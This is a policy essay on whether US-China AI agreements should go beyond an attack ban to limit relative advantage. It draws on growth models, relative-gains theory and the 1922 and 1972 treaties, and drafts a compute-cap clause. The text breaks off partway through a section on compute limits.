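# Limiting relative advantage in AI agreements: compute caps, capability gaps, benefit sharing, joint development and non-interference

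## What a ban on AI attack leaves open

Two states that compete over artificial intelligence (the discussion is nearly always about the United States and China) could promise never to use it to attack each other. Such an attack ban would cover military strikes and anything else the parties agree to treat as comparable, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. Each side could still build better systems and get richer from them, and the ban would not limit how far ahead one of them could get.

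In the extreme case, an actor's lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage. An attack ban is aimed at the obvious route to domination, which is military. But *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes a way to get there through economic growth alone, without aggression or breaking any international norm.

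The size of a lead depends a good deal on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. How long the lead lasts depends on diffusion, which is the spread of the leader's technology to others by publication, trade, imitation or theft.

Even if the follower trusts the ban completely, it still has reasons to worry. The leader might outgrow it, or might gain influence inside it through AI persuasion and quiet cyber intrusion that nobody would class as an attack. Trust in a promise between states also normally rests on each side's ability to punish the other for breaking it. If the leader's economy becomes ten times the size of the follower's, the follower mostly loses that ability and depends on the goodwill of future governments. Davidson sets aside the question of whether other countries would use force to stop one country from pulling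 away. In the real world, the threat of force gives the follower some protection, but it also gives up that protection if it signs an attack ban and intends to keep it.

Four kinds of proposal go further than an attack ban. A relative-advantage limit restricts how far one party may get ahead of the other, regardless of how it uses the lead, usually by capping compute or the gap in capability between the two sides' best systems. A benefit-sharing clause requires a party to share money, access, compute or know-how that it gains from AI. Joint development has the rivals build advanced systems together, so that neither has them alone. A non-interference commitment is a promise not to interfere with the other party's infrastructure or political processes, even by means that fall short of an attack.

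All four would be hard to negotiate, and the effort only makes sense if a lawful lead really could turn into dominance.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson starts from ordinary economic growth, which in recent history has been roughly exponential, with countries doubling their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. If American output is eight times British output today and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times British output in a century.

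He expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include the automation of physical labour as well as cognitive work. At present an economy cannot use its output to manufacture more workers. With AGI it can: output pays for chips and robots, the chips and robots are labour, and the extra labour produces more output, some of which goes into still more chips and robots. This loop makes the growth rate itself climb over time, a pattern that economists call superexponential growth. Davidson illustrates it with a hyperbolic equation:

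Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time in years, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The formula comes from the rule that an economy's growth rate at any moment equals k times its current output, so a bigger economy grows faster.

If two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40 and k is 1/1200, the larger initially grows at 5% a year (60/1200) and the smaller at 3.3%.

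| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | about 92% |

The smaller economy's output nearly triples in 19 years, which is strong growth by any historical standard, but the economy still becomes marginal. The change is slow at first. The larger economy's share rises by less than seven percentage points over the first ten years, but by about seventeen over the four years from year 15. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence of divergence would not have it until quite late.

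The larger economy's denominator reaches zero in year 20 and its output becomes infinite, so the formula can only describe growth before some physical limit takes hold. Growth is extremely fast even before then, with the larger economy's next doubling taking two and a half years from year 15 and six months from year 19. Davidson accepts that one country could become the vast majority of the world economy only if output came to double every couple of years. He finds such growth plausible because he thinks both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks near the limits of technology.

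The example assumes that there is no trade or diffusion and that both economies start growing in this way on the same day. Most of Davidson's essay is about what happens without these simplifications.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade extensively draw on each other's output, so growth should be compared between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it entered a period of superexponential growth without trading partners, while all other countries traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

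That is a high bar, but he thinks it could be reached. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The US share can't itself rise eightfold, because it is already a quarter, but the figure works if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3. A bloc could get there sooner, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

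Trade also gives the leader a reason not to break off. If the two economies in the example above trade so thoroughly that both grow at a rate set by their joint output of 100, each grows at 8.3% a year and their shares stay at 60 and 40 permanently. The larger economy can become dominant by breaking off, but its growth initially drops to 5%, and it reaches the explosive phase in year 20 instead of year 12.

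Breaking off trade would probably hurt a country more than such a simple sum suggests, because no country makes everything it needs. Semiconductors are the standard example. Their production is spread across many countries, and an American economy cut off from ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips, would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson gives this objection little weight. He argues that if a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. He also thinks it could avoid most of the damage by decoupling gradually, or by using the threat of a break to obtain a trade deal that preserves its ability to pull ahead. A temporary setback may also seem minor when output doubles every year or faster.

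This argument depends heavily on the assumption that everyone would be hurt equally. Losing the supply of chip-making machines would set a side back much more than losing cheap consumer goods, and which rival is more exposed depends on who controls which steps of the supply chain when trade breaks down. Self-sufficiency may therefore matter more in a contest between two particular states than it does in Davidson's general argument.

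### Diffusion

The objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that a country behind the technological frontier can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself. Copying let Japan and China grow much faster than the United States during the decades when they were catching up. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them.

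A leader that wanted to stop this would have to guard against many kinds of leak. Davidson thinks that OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing its o1 model with a graph showing how performance rose as the model used more computation per answer. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its outputs. Spies and hackers are hard to keep out, and a buyer can take a chip or a robot apart to study how it works.

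He also argues that AGI would give the leading country abundant cognitive labour, but that this labour is most valuable when combined with factories, machines, raw materials and human hands, most of which are in other countries. For example, American AI systems would end up instructing workers in German factories on how to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they helped to build, would be in Germany. An American government could forbid the sale of AI labour to foreign factories, but it would give up large revenues and risk losing the market to Chinese companies. American companies, competing fiercely with one another, would have strong reasons to sell.

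So blocking diffusion would take a large, coordinated effort by a government, against the commercial interests of its own companies. It would also conflict with values that many Americans hold, since it would mean shutting fellow democracies out of trade and making everyone poorer, including Americans, for the sake of dominance. Davidson sees two ways a country might do it anyway. A small group might seize power, use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, and prevent any trade that spread technology. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries, for ideological or national security reasons, by extending existing export controls on AI chips. A bloc led by China could do the same if China pulled ahead.

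Davidson considers one more deterrent, the fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of a hundred people with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would hold back a bloc united by a common ideology, and a single country hardly needs to worry, because its government can stop half of the economy from splitting off. The fear of precedent therefore gives the weaker of two rival states very little protection.

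He labels the whole essay speculative. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. He is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc from passing 90% of world output.

The leader would have to refuse to sell some products, guard its research, tighten export controls and steer its allies' trade. A state can do all of this without attacking anyone, and can begin at any time after signing an attack ban. The follower therefore partly fears the leader's future trade policy, and even complete trust in the ban would not remove that fear.

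### Resources that nobody owns yet

In a separate argument, Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that used a temporary lead to take control of the solar system's energy and materials would therefore hold more than 99.9% of the resources within reach, and could plausibly go on to control whatever lies beyond.

It is less clear that a country could become dominant this way, and Davidson leaves the question open. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources, particularly if the others saw what was coming and resisted. The scramble would widen the gap only if it had some winner-takes-all feature, such as an advantage for whoever arrives first, or if the leader persuaded the other countries that it would respect their sovereignty afterwards.

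He is more confident that space could make an existing lead permanent. Suppose that one country has reached 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it reaches the limits of technology, its growth stops, and the others slowly catch up. But if it has meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system, catching up in technology no longer helps them much. This weakens the reassurance that leads fade as technology spreads. A country that expects to catch up in thirty years still has reason to care how much of space the leader is allowed to claim before then.

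Davidson also considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's productive physical capital before a competitor broke the monopoly. He puts that capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. He would bet against monthly doublings immediately after AGI, when he estimates each doubling would take about a year, but in a later note he calls them more plausible if AI has by then rapidly improved its own software. A treaty between two governments would constrain such a company only through the government with jurisdiction over it, which would have strong security reasons of its own to step in.

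### When a lead fades and when it compounds

Most economists do not accept that AGI would speed up growth so much, as Davidson acknowledges. If they are right, his mechanism fails because growth would stay roughly exponential. A 60 to 40 split would then stay 60 to 40 as long as both sides grew at similar rates, and a lead in AI would be worth about as much as leads in earlier technologies were.

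Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI can replace human labour entirely or will still need it. If some of the work still requires people, their supply limits how fast total output can grow, and more output no longer leads to more labour and then to still more output. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, notes that economists typically treat new technology as a complement to human labour. Sytsma nevertheless assumes complete replacement in his main model, because common definitions of AGI imply it, and then examines when an early lead would last.

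Sytsma calls the lasting kind of advantage a decisive economic advantage. It is a competitive regime in which an initial lead compounds, gaps in productivity and income keep widening, and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. It can follow from a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, but it can also grow out of a modest lead. Sytsma notes that the term describes a capacity to dominate and does not imply an intention to do so.

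The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. The gap in income between them comes from three other gaps:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Each Δ is the leader's value minus the follower's, on a logarithmic scale. Δy is the gap in output per person, Δκ the gap in capital per person, Δx the gap in the quality of technology, and Δz the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each bloc uses AI across its economy. The constant α is capital's share of output. Separating quality from deployment is useful because a country can have the best model in the world and still gain little from it if few firms use it.

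Gaps in quality and deployment widen each other, because better systems are worth using in more places and wider use generates experience and data that improve the systems. Deployment slows when it outruns the available hardware, but the richer bloc can pay for more hardware. Diffusion and the slow response of investment to opportunity counteract the widening.

Whether the lead fades or grows can depend on how much each gap widens the other. Suppose, purely for illustration and leaving out hardware, that the quality and deployment gaps are equal and that diffusion alone would close 10% of each per year. If each gap also adds 5% of its size to the other every year, both shrink by 5% a year and the lead fades. If each adds 15%, both grow by 5% a year, although diffusion is as strong as before. Either gap would shrink without the other, and this growth doesn't require AI systems to redesign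 their successors.

Sytsma distinguishes four cases by whether capital responds quickly or slowly to differences in productivity and whether hardware limits deployment. Divergence is possible in all four. Fast-moving capital amplifies a technological lead at once, while slow capital gives the follower time to catch up. Scarce hardware holds the leader back at first, but it becomes a barrier to the follower if the leader's profits pay for new capacity faster than the follower can invest.

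Nobody knows how strong these forces are, so he ran the model over thousands of combinations of assumptions. Two patterns recurred. In one, diffusion and slow investment reduced the early lead and the blocs converged. In the other, the feedback passed a threshold and even a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. He counted a hundredfold gap in income as a severe case. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was enough to produce dominance but wasn't required, since wide deployment and reinvested profits could produce it too.

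The follower could delay or prevent dominance driven by accumulation, but its actions generally had little effect on an intelligence explosion already under way. In both cases, early action was much more effective than late action, even when the late effort was more intense. Sytsma therefore recommends monitoring the feedback (how fast deployment grows, how heavily each side invests in hardware, and how much the models improve with use) as well as capability milestones. On this account, a limit that takes effect only once the gap is alarming would come too late to do much.

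Sytsma acknowledges considerable limits to the model. It has only one kind of good and assumes that AI systems work reliably, which leaves out misuse, alignment failures (systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) and loss of human control. An appendix relaxes the assumption that AI fully replaces human labour and finds that a decisive economic advantage can still arise. Sytsma presents the results as a description of how such an economy would behave under idealised conditions, not as a forecast. How often dominance occurs in the simulations also depends on the ranges he chose for the assumptions. The model therefore gives good reason to take lasting economic dominance seriously as a possibility, with or without the explosive growth in Davidson's equation, but it provides little evidence of how probable that outcome is.

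### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The two governments have not discussed anything close to this subject in their talks. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as one item in a round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

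Later that month Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House announcement reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a continuing dialogue, which the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI. The Chinese side says the dialogue's purpose is to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, according to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

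In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

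Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times covered his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

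It is unclear how far this agreement can be relied on. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems. The same Czech report says Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding widens an older one. Neither government has explained what would count as a major operation, how much human involvement would be enough, or who would check. Even a precise version would fall short of an attack ban, because it governs only who decides to attack. A commander who personally approved a strike planned by an AI system would comply with it.

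American policy is still to keep the lead in AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Davidson thinks a leading bloc would have to extend restrictions like those on chips to outgrow its rivals. A Chinese planner who had read his essay would notice the resemblance, although the restrictions don't show that Washington has this aim.

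Trump told the APEC leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has argued for wider sharing, saying in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warning that unequal access could create new historical injustices. Xi's remarks are closer to the language of a benefit-sharing clause, but he addressed them to developing countries and did not offer to accept any restriction on China's own development.

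The two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither side is known to have announced a result from it or accepted a limit on how fast or how far it may develop AI. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). A trade truce between their countries is due to expire on 10 January 2027.

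## Writing a limit on advantage so that a breach can be recognised

Drafters of a term for the two governments have to decide early whether it should restrict what a party does with a lead in AI or how large that lead may become. A ban on attacks restricts only conduct, whereas a party can breach a limit on relative advantage without harming anyone.

The case for a narrow attack ban is mostly practical. The victim of an attack usually notices it, so neither side needs inspectors in the other's data centres. Officials already have a fairly good idea of what counts as an attack when it involves missiles or bombs, though cyber operations are less clear. The ban also restricts the leader very little, because both sides can go on building, selling and growing. Each side gives up the same thing, so there isn't much to negotiate.

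With a broad limit there is a great deal to haggle over, because the parties have to agree on how much each may have. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that would both gain from an agreement but prefer different versions of it. Each can hold out in the hope that the other gives in. In the least efficient outcome of the model, when the two states are in the same position, the yearly rate at which each gives in is:

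r(y + c) / (x − y)

Here x is what a state gets each year from the deal it prefers, y is what it gets each year from the other deal, c is its yearly cost of having no deal, and r is its discount rate, or how much less it values a benefit for each year of waiting. In Fearon's example x is 1, y is 0, c is 5 and r is 10%. Each state then gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the chance of an agreement within the first year is about 63%. If c is only 0.5, that chance falls to about 10%. A lower discount rate also delays agreement, because states that care more about the future will fight harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time. A permanent limit on AI would therefore be especially hard to negotiate.

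A government that expects to win the race has a further reason to wait. Fearon quotes a memo from June 1955 in which John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". An American official who expects the US lead in AI to grow could make the same argument today.

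The main argument for a broad limit on a leader's advantage is that a breach happens while the other side can still respond. If an agreement bans only attacks, the leader doesn't break it until the day it attacks, when it may already be too strong for anyone to punish. Fearon points out that tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering each breach in kind, can fail when today's gains change who has the stronger position tomorrow.

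A lead can also matter when nobody attacks. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) presents a model in which arms influence how two states settle their disputes, as well as deterring attacks and taking territory. A fast-growing lead also puts the attack ban itself at risk. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war, including preventive war. A follower that has signed an attack ban but sees the gap widening every month has a reason to strike while it still can. A limit that slowed the shift would make the ban easier to keep.

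### When a rival's larger gain matters

A broad limit is worth this trouble only if a state has good reason to mind its rival gaining more than it does. Scholars of international relations argued about this in the 1980s and 1990s. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist view, which starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. He wrote that the basic goal of states is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities" (quoted by the political scientist Lieshout). On this view, a state will reject an agreement that would make it much better off if it believes its partners will gain more. Grieco's opponents, the neoliberal institutionalists, assumed that states care mainly about their own absolute gains.

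*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces the difference to states' circumstances rather than their preferences. The states in Powell's model want only to do well for themselves, but they worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could later use it against them. Whether the rival could do so depends on whether force is usable at an acceptable cost.

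In a simplified example, two states each have resources worth 100 and equally share a disputed prize, also worth 100. A trade deal would give one state 30 and the other 5. If they later fight over the prize, each state's chance of winning all of it equals its share of their combined resources. Without the deal, the odds are even and a war would only cost money. With the deal, the state that gained more has 130 of the combined 235, so its chance of winning is 55.3%.

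If war costs each side 10, attacking brings the bigger gainer 45.3 on average, less than the 50 it already has, so it stays at peace and the smaller gainer keeps its 5. If war costs each side only 2, attacking brings the bigger gainer 53.3 on average. The smaller gainer can then expect 42.7 from the prize instead of 50, a loss of 7.3, which is more than the 5 it got from the deal. The smaller gainer should therefore refuse the deal, even though it cares only about its own total.

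Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more states. If a deal gives one state 3 and its partner 5, the first state falls 2 behind its partner. If eight other states are outside the deal, it also moves 3 ahead of each of them. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on them. The dispute matters less for AI because competition at the frontier is mostly between two states, which is close to the case where Snidal agrees that relative gains impede cooperation.

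Powell's result seems more reassuring at first. War between two nuclear powers would be enormously destructive, so the United States and China look like the pair in the example with a war cost of 10, and neither should worry much if the other gains more.

### Dominance that needs no force

Powell's result reassures the follower only if every effective way of turning a lead into concessions is costly for the leader. Suppose war still costs 10, but the leader can get the same result at a cost to itself of 2 by cutting off chips or AI services that the follower's economy depends on. The leader then has about as much reason to use its advantage as it had when war cost little. Nuclear weapons make invasion costly, but a threat to use them in a quarrel over the price of AI services would hardly be credible.

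Fearon defines the problem broadly enough to cover this. A state has a relative-gains problem if it fears that its partner's larger gain will lead to military danger or "state-led economic extortion". Grieco studied trade talks between the United States and the European Community, and Michael Mastanduno studied American policy towards Japan. Both found governments bargaining hard for advantage, but Fearon sees little sign that those governments feared extortion. They seem mostly to have worried about the prosperity of their own industries, which he counts as ordinary bargaining. So there is not much evidence that this fear has blocked trade agreements. But nobody expected a trade deal to make one partner ten times as rich as the other, which is roughly what some people expect of AI.

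If the leader outgrows the follower but never puts pressure on it, the follower may be richer than ever, and on Fearon's definition it has no relative-gains problem. It still loses wherever the two compete for something of fixed size. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay that builds on Powell's work, makes the general point that when two states divide such a good, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. Territory is the usual example, and the energy and materials of the solar system would be another. A drafter could deal with that worry separately, through rules on who may claim what in space.

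Fearon adds that a relative-gains problem blocks an agreement only if the states can't divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. A leader that shared enough of its gains would not need a cap, which is a serious argument for benefit sharing. Fearon notes that those who stress relative gains have not explained why such a division should be impossible. One possible reason is that the states would have to haggle again over the size of the payments.

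### "Unilateral advantage" in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union once tried to renounce advantage in general terms. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Basic Principles of Relations* in Moscow on 29 May 1972. In the text, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, both sides recognise that seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" conflicts with their aims of avoiding confrontation and settling differences peacefully.

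The document doesn't explain what an advantage is or when it becomes unilateral. The parties only recognised that efforts to gain one were inconsistent with their objectives, which isn't quite a promise to avoid them. The last of the twelve principles left each side's existing obligations to other countries unchanged. So when one side sent arms to an ally, it could claim to be meeting an old obligation even if its rival saw a bid for advantage.

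According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviet side drafted the declaration, the Americans accepted it without significant changes, and it "papered over" the interests that divided them. Soviet leaders valued its language about equality, which they took to mean that Washington accepted them as an equal and would stop trying to bargain from strength or shut them out of regional settlements. The document also committed both sides to "peaceful coexistence", which in Soviet doctrine ruled out war between the two systems but allowed ideological struggle and support for revolutionary movements. American officials hoped that the sentence on unilateral advantage would restrain such support.

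For about a year the two governments treated the document as an achievement. In *Letter dated 2 June 1972*, their ambassadors to the United Nations, Malik and Bush (1972), asked the president of the Security Council to circulate it. The preamble to the two governments' agreement on preventing nuclear war, reproduced in FAS (1973), also refers to it.

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned of the attack a few days in advance but did not warn Washington. The Soviet Union then armed the Arab side while the United States armed Israel. When Brezhnev suggested he might send troops alone to enforce a ceasefire, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. Afterwards Henry Kissinger, by then the US secretary of state, arranged the separation of the armies largely without Moscow. Zierler (2004), in *The Test of Detente*, treats the war as the test of the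 whole relationship. Each government could accuse the other of seeking unilateral advantage, and the text of their agreement gave no way to decide who was right. By the following summer Air University Review (1974), a US military journal, was calling for American strength to counter Soviet "aims for unilateral advantage".

Better wording would not have stopped the two powers from competing in the Middle East, and they might never have signed a document that tried to. But precise wording can make a breach easier to recognise, as another agreement from the same summit shows. Three days earlier, Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors at each. It also restricted where they could build early-warning radars. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk,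 deep inside the Soviet Union, where the treaty did not allow one. The two governments argued for years about whether that particular radar broke the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it did.

### Tonnage in 1922

The naval treaty that the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington on 6 February 1922 is an older and closer precedent, because it limited the relative strength of rivals. It is best known for the ratio of 5:5:3 between the American, British and Japanese battle fleets. The treaty itself turned the ratio into a fixed tonnage for each country:

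| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Any future warship, other than a carrier, counted as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The negotiators also had to agree on how to weigh a ship. They settled on its displacement with crew, ammunition and stores on board but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers, and they specified a ton of 2,240 pounds.

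The signatories had to tell one another when they began a new capital ship or carrier and how large it would be. There were no inspections. This was enough for battleships, because a shipyard took several years to build one and could hardly hide it. A few thousand extra tons on a smaller ship were easier to conceal, and both Japan and Italy built cruisers well over the limit. British officials could confirm this for one Italian cruiser, the *Gorizia*, only because it needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936.

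The treaty largely ended the race in battleships for more than a decade, but the competition moved to cruisers. A cruiser of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns fell just outside the definition of a capital ship, and the treaty did not limit how many a country could have. All five navies built cruisers of this size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit them, mainly because Britain and the United States wanted different kinds of cruiser. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty put ceilings on American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

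Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage at Washington but accepted 60%, along with a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the lower figure, and they resented the public ranking of their country as much as the military disadvantage. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. It left at the end of 1936, and in 1937 it began work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. Because the treaty was precise, everyone knew when the limits would lapse and who had ended them, but that precision had also made Japan's inferior position obvious.

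### Five tests for a term

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fearon calls this treaty "straightforwardly self-enforcing", because each side could easily tell whether the other had resumed atmospheric tests and could then resume its own. Talks on a ban that included underground tests had stalled for years over inspections. Together with the agreements of 1922 and 1972, this suggests five tests for a term that limits advantage:

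1. It names a quantity, such as tons of warship or the number of interceptors. "Advantage" isn't one.
2. It sets a threshold, so that both sides know in advance how much is too much.
3. The parties have agreed on how to measure the quantity. A limit of 35,000 tons means little until they have decided whether to include the fuel.
4. When someone crosses the threshold, everyone can tell which party did it.
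5. The other party can find out in time to do something about it.

Whether a party can discover a breach in time to respond depends on the response window, the time between the breach and the point at which it becomes decisive. If the window is twelve months, and a party needs eight months to discover the breach and six to organise a response, the term fails even if discovery is certain. A lower threshold can help, because a party that crosses it is further from a decisive lead, but it also forbids more activity that would have been harmless.

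An attack ban does well on the first four tests if the parties define an attack carefully. It can fail badly on timing, since the victim may learn of the breach only when the attack succeeds.

Fearon cites several studies finding that states usually keep their agreements. But he also discusses an objection by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argue that states agree only to what they expect to be able to enforce. If so, the good record comes from fairly modest commitments and doesn't show that states would keep a demanding limit on AI.

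### Rewriting a vague clause

A first draft of a broad limit might read:

> Neither party shall seek a decisive advantage over the other in artificial intelligence.

This has the same defects as the sentence from 1972. Every AI laboratory seeks an advantage, and nobody can be sure that an advantage is decisive until it has determined the outcome.

The clause needs a quantity to limit, and compute is easier to work with than a country's share of world output, because chips are physical objects that one can count. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any stock of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. A limit on output share would address the follower's fear that the leader will outgrow it, but output depends on the decisions of millions of people, and a country that reached the limit could comply only by making itself poorer or its rivals richer.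 The warning would also come late, because in Davidson's growth example the gap widens slowly at first and then very fast.

A good reason to copy the treaty of 1922 and give each party its own fixed limit is that a party can breach a ratio without doing anything. Suppose an agreement says that neither party may have more than one and a half times the other's compute. If one party has 12 million H100-equivalents and the other has 8 million, the larger party is exactly at the limit. If the smaller party then retires old chips equivalent to a million H100s, the ratio rises to about 1.7 and the larger party is in breach. The smaller party could do this on purpose.

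The parties must also settle which chips count, what each model is worth in H100-equivalents, and who answers for a data centre in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents. A revised clause could read as follows, with figures that are only placeholders:

> Each party shall keep its AI chips at or below 10 million H100-equivalents. Annex A lists the chips that count and the value of each. A chip in a party's territory counts towards that party's total. A chip in a third country counts towards the total of the party whose companies use most of the chip's capacity. Each party is responsible for the companies under its jurisdiction. Each party shall report its total every three months, and any new site of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents six months before the site receives power. Annex B sets out the inspections. A party whose total exceeds the limit is in breach, whatever its purpose.

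This version passes the first four tests. Whether it passes the fifth depends on how quickly inspectors could find unreported chips and how much a party could do with them before then.

The rewriting has also changed the parties' promise from renouncing a decisive advantage to limiting their chips. One party could stay under 10 million chips and still pull far ahead by writing better software or by using AI more widely across its economy, which are two of the gaps in Sytsma's model. Just as the navies turned to cruisers, each side would put its effort into whatever the clause leaves out. Equal ceilings don't guarantee equal strength either, because a ceiling of 10 million doesn't protect a party with 4 million chips until it can afford to build more. The list in Annex A would go out of date with every new generation of chips. The clause also restricts a data centre that serves hospitals as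 much as one that serves an army.

The drafter can recover a little of what was lost. The original sentence could go into the preamble as a statement of purpose, and a further article could require the parties to meet within 30 days whenever one of them believes that something outside Annex A is having the same effect as extra chips. This article would not limit software or anything else that Annex A omits, but it would create a duty that a party would visibly break by failing to attend.

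## Limiting compute: ceilings, national shares and growth rates

The revised clause caps how many AI chips each country may have. A drafter could instead limit the size of a single training run, the ratio between the two countries' chip stocks, or how fast those stocks grow. All four limits could slow AI development, but they have very different effects on one country's lead over the other.

| Limit | Example | What happens to a lead |
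|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on a training run | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP | The follower can catch up in model quality, but the leader can still run more copies of its models |
| Ceiling on a national chip stock | 10 million H100-equivalents each | The lead in chips shrinks once the leader reaches the ceiling, if the follower can keep building |
| Ratio between nations | No more than twice the rival's chips | The lead in chips cannot exceed the ratio |
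| Limit on growth | No more than one doubling a year | Both sides slow down and the ratio stays roughly where it was |

A fixed ratio between the two sides' compute limits relative advantage directly. A national ceiling also does so if it is low enough to stop the leader from adding compute, while a ceiling on training compute limits it only partly. A growth limit that is the same for both sides slows them both and mostly preserves the initial lead.

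### What it takes to close a fivefold lead

Suppose the leader has five units of compute and the follower has one. If an agreement allows both to double their compute every year and both do, the ratio stays at 5 to 1, while the absolute gap grows from 4 units to 8 after one year and 16 after two.

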